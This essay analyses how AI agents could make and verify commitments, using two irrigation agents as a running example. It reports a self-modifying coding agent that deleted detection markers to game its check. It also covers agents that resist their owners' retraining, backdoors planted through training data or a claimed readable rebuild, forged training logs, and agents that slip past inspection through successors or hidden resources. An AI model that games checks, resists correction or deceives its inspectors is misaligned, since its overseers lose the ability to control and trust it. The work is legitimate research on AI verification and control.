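Ethereum's developers have begun to build shared infrastructure for agents. The *ERC-8004* standard defines three registries, which give each agent an identity, collect feedback from clients, and record independent checks of an agent's work. These checks can use a proof, an attestation, or a rerun of the work by someone who has put up a stake. The standard leaves others to set penalties for false checks.

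The first two registries started on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied all registrations made on three blockchains until May 13. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3%, 4% and 15% of the agents on the three blockchains had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents. The registry for independent checks is the closest to what a credible commitment needs, but they found no confirmed deployment of it on any of the three main networks.

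An identity in this system also provides little information about which network is running. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) notes that the identity is a token its owner can transfer to someone else. An agent could publish a hash of its weights in its registration, but the owner can change the entry later. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should tie together the operator, the model version, the authority to spend money and evidence of past behaviour.

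Sun, Xiong and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards, including ERC-8004 and ERC-8183. None fully ensures that only work meeting the agreed terms is accepted. Seven do so in part or under extra assumptions, and five don't at all. Some of the five only handle payments, and their designers never claimed that they check the work.

The two irrigation agents know each other, so they could do without registries and reputations, but they would need an evaluator contract that accepts only outputs of the network they inspected. ERC-8183 allows such a contract, but the agents would have to write it themselves. They would also have to change the rule that refunds the eastern agent when time runs out.

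## Does a verified commitment survive self-modification and successors?

A smart contract can keep using an inspected network whatever happens to the agent that signed the contract. Most promises, though, depend on what the agent itself does later, and by then it may have changed. Suppose the two irrigation agents agree to draw equal amounts from the reservoir every week for ten years. At the start, the western agent inspects the eastern agent's network and correctly concludes that it would keep the promise and that this network is the one running the pumps.

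### Ways around a correct inspection

The eastern district could still end up with more than its share.

- **Further training.** In the third year, the eastern agent trains its network on new weather records to improve its forecasts. The updated network also pumps more in a drought.
- **Changed instructions or memory.** The weights stay the same, but someone deletes the western agent's signed commitment from the eastern agent's memory. The network promised to share only if the western agent committed, so it stops sharing.
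- **A new agent.** The eastern agent builds a second agent to look after the orchards and gives it its own pumps. The new agent never promised anything.
- **Resources moved beyond the promise.** The eastern agent digs a canal that diverts the river above the reservoir. It then faithfully takes half of what little water still arrives.
- **Arrangements made before the inspection.** A month earlier, the eastern agent paid a contractor to open the dam's lowest outlet in the first dry August.

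A hash of the weights would reveal the retraining. A hash of the memory would change after the deletion, but an honest agent's memory also changes all the time, so a new memory hash is weak evidence of anything. In the orchard agent, canal and contractor examples, the inspected network doesn't change, so the hash of its weights wouldn't change either.

### Systems that already change themselves

Systems from 2025 could already make some of these changes. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite its own program and kept the variants that worked. The best one solved 50% of the tasks they used from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, compared with 20% for the original. The weights of the underlying language model never changed, so hashing them would not have detected the rewrites.

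The researchers also tried to use this process to stop agents from claiming to have run tools they hadn't. One variant got a perfect score by removing the markers their check looked for, despite instructions not to. An agent that rewrites itself to score well can disable a safeguard even if nobody wants it to.

Other systems change their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material from short passages and then train on it. The model then answered 47.0% of questions about the passages correctly without being shown the passages again, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passages alone. But as it learned new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones. Ten years of updates might similarly weaken a model's disposition to keep a promise.

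Models also help build their successors. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. People set up and supervised all of these projects, and newer systems can probably do more.

### Why an agent would want to escape

An agreement is only worth verifying if someone would gain by breaking it. With no deal, the eastern agent gets 1. It gets 3 if it turns itself into an agent that keeps its word and the western agent can see this. Once the western agent has committed itself, the eastern agent would get 5 by changing itself back. An agent that cares only about outcomes therefore gains 2 by binding itself and another 2 by later reversing the change.

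Even if the western agent has verified that the network takes half the water whenever it writes a pumping order, the network might still order its own retraining. The western agent also has to check that choice, and every other choice that could change who controls the water.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a similar conflict in causal and evidential decision theory, the two most popular theories of rational choice. An agent that follows either theory might wish it could credibly threaten to punish anyone who breaks a contract. But once someone has broken the contract, punishing them is irrational under both theories if it harms the agent at all.

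Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Committing to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays on heads, when an ordinary agent would keep its $10.

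An updateless agent would not want to undo a promise it was right to make. That doesn't make it honest in general, because being faithful benefits it only if others can tell. If a disguised defector passed the western agent's inspection more than half the time, an updateless agent facing the standard payoffs would pose as faithful and then defect, because that would be the best policy. It might also carry out threats even when doing so harms it, for the same reason that it keeps its promises.

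### Goals may last longer than promises

The main argument that agents won't change themselves comes from Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also work towards it. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gave a formal version. Hibbard's agent changes itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects, and it never chooses to change its utility function, the rule that scores how desirable each outcome is to the agent.

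Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, with each action the agent does something in the world and chooses its policy or utility function for the next step, so it can change either in any way at any time. It values an action by adding up the utility it expects at each later step, giving less weight to later steps. Whether the argument holds depends on which utility function the agent uses to calculate this sum and which policy it expects to follow.

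| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Gives itself a utility function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Is indifferent to changes, so it may damage itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goal |

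Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug: one command, which isn't a chess move, sets the agent's utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent enters the command because its future self will then always have a utility of 1. A realistic agent doesn't, because that future self would have no reason to win at chess. They proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function. This holds for every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, while Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified.

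The theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep its promise, however. Suppose the eastern agent is realistic and its utility is its district's payoff. Once the western agent has committed itself, the eastern agent gets 3 if it keeps the inspected network and 5 if it replaces it with one that drains the reservoir. Its original utility function favors the replacement, so a realistic agent breaks its promise in order to pursue the same goal as before.

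Goal preservation helps only if keeping promises is part of the goal. Suppose the agent's utility function subtracts k points for a broken promise. Breaking the promise then yields 5 − k points, which is worse than the 3 points for keeping it if k exceeds 2. A realistic agent would also refuse to delete the penalty, because it foresees that it would then break the promise, which counts as a loss under its present utility function.

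But the penalty has to apply to any breach the agent brings about. If the agent loses k points only when it breaks the promise itself, it can build the orchard agent, let that agent take the water and still get 5. If the agent judges breaches by the reservoir gauge, it could also tamper with the gauge. Everitt and colleagues warn that their result doesn't stop their chess agent from altering the chessboard program to report wins.

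Their theorem also assumes that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. They call this mainly a technical assumption, but inspection violates it, since the western agent responds differently to different networks. In one of their theorems, Demski and colleagues similarly assume that the agent's results depend only on its outward behaviour. Any agent could want to change itself if it were punished for the way it thinks, and an inspector roughly does this when it turns away honest networks because it can't read them.

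It's also unclear how far this applies to language models, which have no explicit utility function to preserve. A model that agrees to routine retraining may not foresee that the training will weaken its promise, which would make it closest to the ignorant agent.

### Trusting a successor that one can't predict

Even an agent that wants its promise to last has to decide which successors to trust. It can't predict everything a smarter successor would do, because then it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in more abstract terms. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, in a paper presented in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015).

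An obvious abstract criterion is that the successor should act only on proof. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the building of very similar agents, which build others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that Löb's theorem, which also lets two FairBots cooperate, is an obstacle to the most straightforward design. Let T be the formal system in which the agents write their proofs, and let □X again mean "X has a proof", here in T.

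1. Agent A₀ takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, which here means that it keeps the promise. Building a successor A₁ is one such action.
2. A₁ will follow the same rule. A₀ can't list everything A₁ will do, but it can prove from A₁'s code that A₁ will take an action b only if □Safe(b).
3. To conclude that A₁'s actions will be safe, A₀ also needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that A₁ might take.
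4. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if it also proves Safe(b).
5. So A₀ would have to prove the safety of each of those actions beforehand, and the Vingean principle says it can't predict its successor in that much detail.

A₀ therefore can't approve A₁, even though A₁ has the same standards. FairBot's trick doesn't help, because proving that opening a valve is safe doesn't make it safe.

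One workaround is to give the successor a weaker proof system. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one proves no false statements about safety, so A₀ can trust a successor that uses the weaker one. But the proof system gets weaker with every generation, and after enough generations it is too weak to approve anything useful.

*Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop, compares more refined solutions. One of them, Marcello's waterfall, allows an endless chain of trusted successors but leads to procrastination. Each version puts off the goal because it trusts the next one to achieve it, so none ever does. An agent that had promised to return some borrowed water "eventually" could trust its successors completely and never return any.

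A modified waterfall and a method called model polymorphism avoid both procrastination and the Löbian obstacle. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle of the form "if a statement has a proof, it is true" in HOL4, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. They avoided contradiction by assuming there is a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics can't prove it exists. Extending the method to model polymorphism requires assuming an infinite hierarchy of such sets.

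A waterfall agent can trust modified successors but not an exact copy of itself, so it has a reason to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. An outside inspector would then have to check a new program each time. Many agents of this kind also can't rely on their own notes. If one reads a statement that it proved and wrote down earlier, it can conclude that it once had a proof, but not that the statement is true. An inspecting agent of this design therefore couldn't rely on its own earlier inspection reports.

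Real agents will probably not act only on formal proofs, as Fallenstein and Soares acknowledged, so Löb's theorem may never be an obstacle in practice. The mathematician Stuart Armstrong also pointed out in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues, who built on this in 2025, say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't choose to modify that version when given the chance. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know exactly what it will later do.

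These results rest on strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also know how valuable its best future action will be without knowing which action that is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. It presents the results as mathematical sketches and describes such theorems as still a long way from practical advice.

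### What the outside inspector has to predict

The western agent's task is harder than the eastern agent's, because the eastern agent at least gets to design its own successors. The western agent has to predict what the eastern network will build, then what that system will build, and so on for ten years. It can't do this case by case, so it needs a property that passes from each agent to the next:

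Keep(A) = A keeps the promise, and gives control of water only to agents A′ for which Keep(A′) holds.

If the eastern agent keeps the promise and creates only successors that meet this same condition, all its successors will keep the promise. But to do this, the eastern agent has to be able to recognise successors that will keep the promise. So the western agent has to judge how good the eastern agent is at inspecting networks, which is the problem the two agents started with.

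If the eastern agent judges successors by formal proof, the western agent can trust its judgement by using a stronger proof system. The eastern agent can't then trust the western agent in the same way, because a result by the logician Kurt Gödel implies that two consistent systems of this kind can't each prove the other consistent, let alone correct about safety. For the two agents to trust each other through inspection, at least one would need to rely on something besides proof.

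Even a small chance of failure in each version adds up over many generations. If each new version keeps the promise with probability 0.99, provided the one before it did, the chance that the promise survives 50 versions is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

Demski and colleagues observe that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences. Similarly, the western agent can't learn from any finite trial whether a promise meant to bind every successor will do so.

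### Remedies

The eastern agent could extend its promise to successors by also agreeing not to build, train, hire or equip anyone who would take more than half. This would cover the orchard agent and the contractor, and a clause about the river would cover the canal. But these additions would make the promise harder to verify, because the western agent would have to check how the network treats each case, including whether it counts giving advice to a human engineer as "equipping" someone.

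The district's owners could also retrain the network themselves. To keep its promise even then, the network would have to resist its owners. Everitt and colleagues list such resistance as a drawback of realistic agents, which will resist correction even if their designers gave them the wrong goal. The owners would probably do better to sign the promise too than to run an agent that resists retraining.

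Repeated inspection can catch changes that no one could have predicted at the first inspection. Unlike at the first inspection, the western agent now has a genuine earlier version of the network to compare with. Wang and colleagues' method of describing how a network's activations have changed requires such a version.

However, random inspections can miss a brief alteration. If the western agent inspects at random moments, once every m days on average, its chance of catching an alteration that lasts s days is 1 − e^(−s/m). If inspections average one a week, an alteration that lasts a week has a 63% chance of being caught. If the eastern agent prepares the altered file elsewhere and loads it for only ten minutes, the chance is about 0.1%.

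The pump controller described earlier would close this gap by accepting only orders that come with a proof or signature from the inspected network. Each updated network would then need a new inspection before the controller accepted its orders, so an agent that keeps learning would need many inspections. Suppose the network makes one pumping decision a week, and the western agent wants a 95% chance of no betrayal in 520 weeks. The betrayal rate then has to be at most about 1 in 10,000, and showing this by testing alone takes about 30,000 tests without a betrayal. One set of tests covers all ten years if the network stays the same, but if it changes every week, the western agent needs 520 sets, or nearly 16 million tests.

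The prospect of future deals can deter some changes that inspection misses. Suppose the western agent stops cooperating for good after a breach, and after each week the arrangement continues with probability δ. By breaching, the other agent gains T − R = 2 points once and loses R − P = 2 points in each later week, of which there are δ/(1 − δ) on average. It therefore does at least as well by keeping its promise if δ is at least one half. If a breach were worth 1,001 points instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.998. Deterrence also requires an uncertain end date. If both agents know which week is the last, nothing deters a breach in that week. Cooperation will then end whatever happens the week before, so nothing deters a breach in that week either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

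**Limiting the means of change** is simpler. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent with only one policy to choose from is an ordinary agent that can't modify itself. In practice, the eastern agent could run its network from memory chips that nobody can rewrite. It could still learn by keeping notes on past events. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as self-modification, because the agent still follows one fixed rule for turning its whole history into actions. But the western agent then has to verify that rule for every history the eastern agent might accumulate.

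Freezing an agent's network prevents anyone from repairing it, and doesn't stop the agent from ordering a new one from somebody else. Another agent relying on the commitment could ask for limits on the first agent's access to computers, but to enforce them it would have to monitor the first agent's purchases and rentals, including any made through other companies.

**Controlling the resource** instead of the agent avoids most of these problems. If the two districts fit the dam with outlets that can release only half the water to each side, the eastern agent can't get more from the reservoir by retraining itself. The outlets have the same limits as the pump filter and contracts that hold assets, so the canal would still work. But for an agreement about water volumes, they seem a better investment than inspecting every new version of a network.

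### Redesigning oneself to be readable

An agent could also use self-modification to strengthen a promise. *Proof of Collusion*, like Leskelä's 2020 survey, suggests that an agent whose workings nobody can read may have reason to rebuild itself so that others can verify it. Leskelä expected that, in that case, commitments would be weak among early AI systems, even capable ones, and would become strong only among their redesigned successors.

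The eastern agent's redesign need not reveal or preserve its old network, because the western agent can inspect only the result, which might be a small program or a network that suits current verification tools. Leskelä noted, however, that a compact design isn't necessarily readable. Building an agent from parts that others can check one by one may not be enough either, because the agent could use trustworthy parts in an underhanded way.

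Becoming readable may also make an agent less capable. Some interpretability researchers argue that many prediction tasks have so many good models that some are probably easy to understand. Leskelä doubted that this extends to general intelligence, especially if agents compete and computing power is limited. An agent that becomes readable but much less capable might lose more than it gains from the deals it can then make.

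Leskelä's main objection is that an agent may have tampered with its surroundings before the redesign. This applies even if the new agent is honest. The old eastern agent could have hired its contractor and then replaced itself with a perfectly readable agent that knows nothing about the contractor and sincerely promises to share the water.

*Proof of Collusion* adds that an agent could plant a backdoor in its own code while claiming to rebuild itself in a readable form. Requiring that form to be simple enough to verify completely would help. So would letting the western agent watch the rebuilding from the start or take part in it.

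## Could agents jointly build a new agent instead of inspecting each other?

By the time Dai and others discussed source code online in 2009, Tim Freeman had proposed a way for an agent to be rebuilt under observation. To prove to agent B that it runs program S, agent A lets itself be replaced by a new agent, A′, which is built while A and B watch. They see that A′ runs S, and A then gives A′ all its resources and shuts down. This avoids Stiennon's objection because A never has to show that it *is* the trustworthy agent.

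Dai changed one step so that B also hands over its resources and shuts down, and A′ replaces both agents. Dai called the technology this requires "secure joint construction".

### Handing over first

The irrigation agents could merge as follows.

1. They exchange proposals until they agree on a decision procedure for the new agent.
2. They build a machine together, and each checks that it runs the agreed procedure.
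3. Each hands over its pumps, accounts and passwords.
4. Both shut down, and the new agent runs the pumps on both banks.

One participant objected that whichever agent hands over first could lose everything if the other then refuses. Dai proposed writing that case into the new agent's program. If both agents hand over, the new agent carries out the deal. If only one does, the new agent acts exactly as that agent would have acted. The table shows the eastern district's payoffs.

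| | Western agent hands over | Western agent keeps its pumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Eastern agent hands over** | 3 | 1 |
| **Eastern agent keeps its pumps** | 1 | 1 |

In three of the four cases there is no deal, and both sides pump as fast as they can. Handing over never lowers the eastern agent's score and can raise it by 2 points, so the agent can safely go first.

The new machine could meet this condition by storing a copy of each old agent. The western agent only has to check that the copy of the eastern agent stays switched off unless the western agent holds back its pumps. It doesn't need to understand the copy, because without a deal it would face the eastern agent anyway.

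The same participant argued that two separately rebuilt agents would work as well as a single joint one. Dai thought the single machine made it easier to see how a transfer could be risk-free. Two machines would have to agree on whether both transfers had happened, and either side might cut the connection between them.

### As powerful as reading source code

Dai conjectured that agents can achieve the same cooperation by merging as by knowing each other's source code. Agents that could read each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and machines running the same procedure are effectively a single machine spread over several places.

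Two participants then turned this into a proof for two-player games. In their merger game, each player submits a joint plan for how both should act and a fallback strategy for itself. If the two plans match, the joint machine carries them out. Otherwise, each player follows its own fallback. A joint plan may use a shared coin toss, which makes it a correlated strategy. The other game in the proof is the one from program equilibrium, where each player submits a program that reads the other's.

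Both games support the same average payoffs: those that some joint plan produces and that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. With the standard payoffs, that guarantee is 1.

1. No equilibrium of either game can give a player less than its guarantee, because that player could switch to defecting regardless of what the other does.
2. In the merger game, both players submit the same plan, with a fallback that holds the other player down to its guarantee. (For two players who may randomise, the minimax theorem says that such a fallback always exists.) A player who submits a different plan gets at most 1 and so gains nothing.
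3. In the program game, both players submit the same program, along with a random whole number from 0 to n − 1. If the programs match, they add the numbers, divide by n and use the remainder to pick a pair of actions from the plan. If they don't match, they use the fallback. As long as one number is random, every remainder is equally likely, so the other player can't influence the result.

Suppose the districts want to choose at random which one drains the reservoir while the other takes half. With n = 2, an even sum could let the east drain it and an odd sum the west, and each district would average 2.5. If each tossed its own coin, they would sometimes both drain it or both take half, and each would average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. They would each get 3 by sharing every time, but a shared coin is useful for things that can't be divided. A plan that gave one district an average of 0.9 would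 fail in both games, since that district could get 1 by defecting.

Dai noticed that the third step works only if the players choose their numbers simultaneously, because otherwise the second player could pick whichever number suited it. To prevent this, each player could first publish a hash of its number combined with random padding. A joint machine avoids this problem because it can toss the coin itself.

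The proof covers which deals the agents can enforce, and it assumes they have the technology to enforce them. Dai said the aim was to eliminate courts, not bargaining.

In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that if people can shut down or alter an agent and all its successors, it seemingly can't merge with an agent that isn't under the same control. To allow a merger, the eastern district's owners, for example, would have to give up their power to retrain the agent that runs their pumps, or share that power with the west.

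### When the new agent is a trained network

Freeman's proposal works best for a program that both agents can read. If the new agent is a neural network, they can agree on the data, the training code and the starting weights, watch every step of training, and still not know what the finished network will do in a drought.

They would also find it harder to agree on what to build. Two agents with explicit utility functions could give the new agent a weighted sum of those functions. Neural networks have no explicit utility functions to add, so the irrigation agents might have to agree on thousands of examples of fair decisions about water, train the new network on them, and hope it generalizes as they intend.

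Joint training makes deliberate deception harder. Neither agent can bring a finished network with a backdoor in it, and random tests are much better at finding accidental faults than hidden triggers. But an agent could still plant a backdoor through the training data, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points can be enough. The agents must therefore either check each other's examples or use data that neither of them chose.

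### Proving how a network was trained

Both agents may not be able to watch the machines throughout a long training run, so they might need evidence that the weights came from the agreed procedure. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a log with the weights at regular checkpoints and the data used in between. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the k training steps that follow, and compares its result with the next checkpoint. If W is the logged result and W′ the verifier's, the check passes when

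d(W, W′) < δ,

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance δ is necessary because different hardware rounds differently. To save work, the verifier repeats only some of the steps.

Jia and colleagues wanted to help developers prove they had trained a model someone else claimed, and check work done by untrusted machines. They argued that forging a log takes at least as much computation as honest training. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) challenged this with an attack that exploits the tolerance.

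A single weight shows how such an attack works. Suppose δ is 0.01, and a forger logs 200 steps that each raise the weight by 0.005, taking it from 0 to 1. For each step, the forger lists data that barely change the weight. A verifier who repeats any step gets a result about 0.005 away from the logged one, which is within δ, so every step passes. Yet training on the listed data would have left the weight near 0. An eastern agent could forge a log in the same way that ends in a network of its own choosing.

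Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack is easy to stop. On one set of images, it worked with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, but failed when they made both ten times smaller. They also found attacks that needed a fraction of the computation and worked across different settings. For example, the original scheme checks the largest changes first, so a forger can steer the verifier towards steps that will pass. They concluded that nobody can make the method provably robust without a better understanding of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to adversaries as unsolved, along with scaling the method to large models.

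The log may not even establish which data the trainer used. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes replacing data points in a log with others that produce almost the same changes in the weights. The true history matters less to the irrigation agents than it would in an ownership dispute, because they want to know whether the agreed data lead to these weights. But they should fix the data and their order beforehand, so that neither can search for harmless-looking examples that push the weights where it wants.

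Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, asked the trainer to prove directly what data a network was trained on. The trainer had to commit to a random seed in advance, and the checks relied on a network doing unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen. They caught every attack then known from the earlier work. However, a network can show these traces for all the declared data and still have learned from undeclared data as well. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, say that such tests are therefore poor at detecting added data, which a western agent worried about a backdoor would need to detect.

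### Newer methods

Zero-knowledge proofs can cover training as well as single outputs, and they need no tolerance for rounding. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs tied to published fingerprints of the dataset, the starting weights and the rules for the run. Two agents could start with a public model and prove only the further training that turns it into a water manager, but they would have to trust the public model.

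Speed is the main problem. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a network with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a network with 10 billion would need about 17 minutes per update, and 100,000 updates would take about three years. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is a recent attempt to make proofs of training efficient for large language models.

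Liu and Sharma's own method has far less overhead. The trainer's computer records every update in a chain of hashes, with fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after each update. Checking the training requires repeating a random selection of these updates. For a network with 2 billion weights, training took at most 19% longer and needed at most 11% more memory.

Part of the saving comes from how the method fingerprints the weights. Suppose a layer had only three weights and the fingerprint was 2w₁ + 3w₂ + 5w₃. Changing only one weight would change the fingerprint, so a cheater would have to change at least two to hide it, for instance by raising w₁ by 3 and lowering w₂ by 2. The real method records many such sums, so a hidden change has to affect many weights, which makes it easier to detect when the verifier repeats the update.

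Random checks are still weak against cheating that needs few updates. If ten false updates are enough and the verifier repeats 1% of all updates, it has about a 10% chance of repeating at least one of them. For a 95% chance, it would have to repeat about 26%. The fast version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and assumes that the trainer can't extract its secrets or imitate it. That assumption may be reasonable for scientists who want to certify their results, but it's risky to make about a capable AI with a season's water at stake. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead, and present the scrambled program as a compromise for speed.

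Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn removed the tolerance altogether. The company trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that every step gives exactly the same bits on different types of hardware. Their software adds numbers in a fixed order, which makes it somewhat slower. It computes each random number from a seed and a position, and keeps the data in the same order however many machines take part. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer, and many people together could check the whole run.

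This suggests a simple way to build an agent jointly. The eastern and western agents agree on the data, code and seed, each trains the network on its own machines, and they compare hashes of the results. If the hashes match, neither agent has to trust the other's hardware or watch it at work. This method requires training the network twice, and a match tells the agents only that the weights came from the agreed data, code and seed. They still have to test or interpret the network to learn how it behaves.

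### Building something smaller

Most agents would probably rather not shut down for the sake of one agreement. They could instead build something that does only part of the job.

| What the agents build | What it controls | What they still have to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A new agent that replaces both | Everything they hand over | How it behaves, and that neither agent kept anything back |
| A readable representative for each agent | Only what its agent gives it | That the agents will respect the result |
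| A delegate for one negotiation | The negotiation, and perhaps some assets | How it behaves there, and who enforces the result |
| An arbitrator | Nothing | That it judges the agents correctly |

An opaque agent could send a short, readable program to negotiate for it. In an online discussion, one participant argued that the agents would then never need to reveal their own code. Their programs could read each other inside a closed environment that outputs only the verdict, and even people could make deals this way. A critic replied that an AI would send a program that negotiated in good faith, without any information about the AI's real goals, and then collect the concessions and defect later. The first participant conceded that the scheme depends on both sides expecting each other to respect the verdict. The program makes a promise credible only if it also controls whatever is promised,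 as the network running a smart contract does.

*Agenda*, a proposal for deals between developers and misaligned AI systems, describes a similar "negotiation box". Each side sends a delegate it trusts, and the delegates bargain in a sealed environment. They publish the result, and then the box and their memories are destroyed. This protects secrets such as the least a side would accept, though the result can still reveal some of them. The proposal treats how to make each side keep its word as a separate problem.

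Leskelä considered delegates whose goals differ from those of the agents that appoint them. A manager whose job is to keep a company in the market regardless of profit will fight a new competitor even when the owners would rather give in, and the competitor has to take this into account. An AI agent could similarly appoint a delegate that values keeping the agreement. But the delegate may be as opaque as the agent that made it, and others need reason to believe its goals are what the agent claims.

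Leskelä mentions, as one solution, training a delegate for a single negotiation in the open, so that the other side can see how the training works. The bitwise method would suit this well, because the delegate could be a small network that takes little compute to train twice. But Leskelä doubts that one can separate negotiating a deal from carrying it out. Somebody still has to run the pumps all summer, and that probably takes a more general agent, which the other side would again have to trust.

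### An arbitrator that only checks promises

Leskelä also described an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents it serves. The agents build it together so that none can secretly bias it. It has no goals of its own. It reports whether an agent intends to keep a promise, but doesn't punish agents that break one. Leskelä thought that agents with unusual preferences might accept such an arbitrator more readily than a ruler. A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* asked whether this would still amount to a "singleton", meaning a single power above all others. The question is fair, because a system that can tell what every other agent intends could do much more than check promises.

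It isn't clear that even a much stronger system could do this. Leskelä compared the problem to reading a salamander's brain, since people can't read a salamander's plans despite having much larger brains. Leskelä expected the arbitrator to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as an agent's origins, its history and small inconsistencies in its behaviour. An agent clever enough to hide these signs could deceive the arbitrator.

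The arbitrator also has to be worth its cost. At the standard payoffs, a verified deal raises the two districts' combined payoff from 2 to 6, so an arbitrator that costs 1,000 points would have to make at least 250 such deals possible. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the agents it judges become more capable. Leskelä worried that the remaining deals might eventually be worth too little to pay for it, but added that this could be a good sign. The agents may need an arbitrator only during an unstable early period, until they have made most of the important agreements.

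All these arrangements need the other side's help, so they are more useful for promises than for threats. For example, a kidnapper can't expect the victim's family to help build a machine that makes his threat credible.

### What the old agents keep back

A full merger largely solves the problem of identity, because the agent that both sides built is the one that controls the pumps. It also makes the old agents' hidden intentions mostly irrelevant, provided that they really shut down. The problem of behaviour remains, because each old agent has to decide whether to trust a successor that it designed only in part and that runs on chips somebody else may have made.

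Joint construction does little to reveal what an agent has kept for itself. Dai's safeguard works only if the new agent can tell whether both sides have handed over everything. The eastern agent could transfer all its known pumps but keep a secret one, or pay a contractor in advance. It can also copy itself, so watching one copy shut down doesn't prove no others exist. Some things may not be transferable, such as a water licence in the eastern agent's name or the loyalty of engineers who have worked with it for years.

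The calculation for disguised networks also applies to a secret pump. If the new agent treats the merger as failed whenever it finds the pump in time, a chance of at least one half that it will do so is enough to deter the eastern agent at the standard payoffs. At much higher stakes, finding the pump in time must be nearly certain. But the western agent now has to search the eastern district's land, accounts and contracts, and no file lists them all.

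How serious this is depends on what the agreement covers. If all the water must pass through gates that the new agent controls, a secret pump further down or a surviving copy of the eastern agent can do little. Money and computing power are much easier to hide, and they don't all pass through one place that the new agent could control.

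## When does it pay to verify, or to be verified?

Searching the eastern district's land and accounts for a secret pump could cost more than the water is worth, and testing a network tens of thousands of times takes compute. When evidence takes resources to gather, an agent will sometimes do without it, and the other agent can take advantage of that. Inspection also has a drawback for the agent being inspected, because its weights reveal much more than whether it will keep a promise.

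### The cost of looking

Suppose only the eastern agent can cheat. The western agent can refuse the deal, in which case each district gets P, or it can deal without inspecting. It can also give up c points for an inspection that reliably shows whether the eastern network will cheat, and deal only if it won't. The table gives the western district's payoff first.

| | Eastern network is honest | Eastern network cheats |
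|---|---|---|
| **Deal without inspecting** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Inspect, then deal or refuse** | 3 − c, 3 | 1 − c, 1 |
| **Refuse without inspecting** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If the eastern agent were always honest, the western agent would stop spending resources on inspections. But without inspections, the eastern agent does better by cheating. So each agent has to vary its choices somewhat unpredictably.

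Let q be the probability that the eastern network cheats. An inspection saves the western agent P − S points whenever it catches a cheat, so it is just worth its cost when q(P − S) = c, or

q = c/(P − S).

Let p be the probability of an inspection. An honest eastern agent gets R, and a cheating one averages (1 − p)T + pP. These are equal when

p = (T − R)/(T − P).

With c = 0.05, the eastern agent cheats 5% of the time and the western agent inspects half the time. The western district averages 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 points and the eastern district 3, compared with 1 each without a deal.

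If c, the number of points the western agent loses by inspecting, falls to 0.01, the eastern agent cheats only 1% of the time. The western agent still inspects half the time, because that rate depends only on how tempting it is to cheat. If draining the reservoir were worth 1,001 points, the western agent would have to inspect 99.8% of the time. If c is more than two thirds of a point, the western agent does better to refuse.

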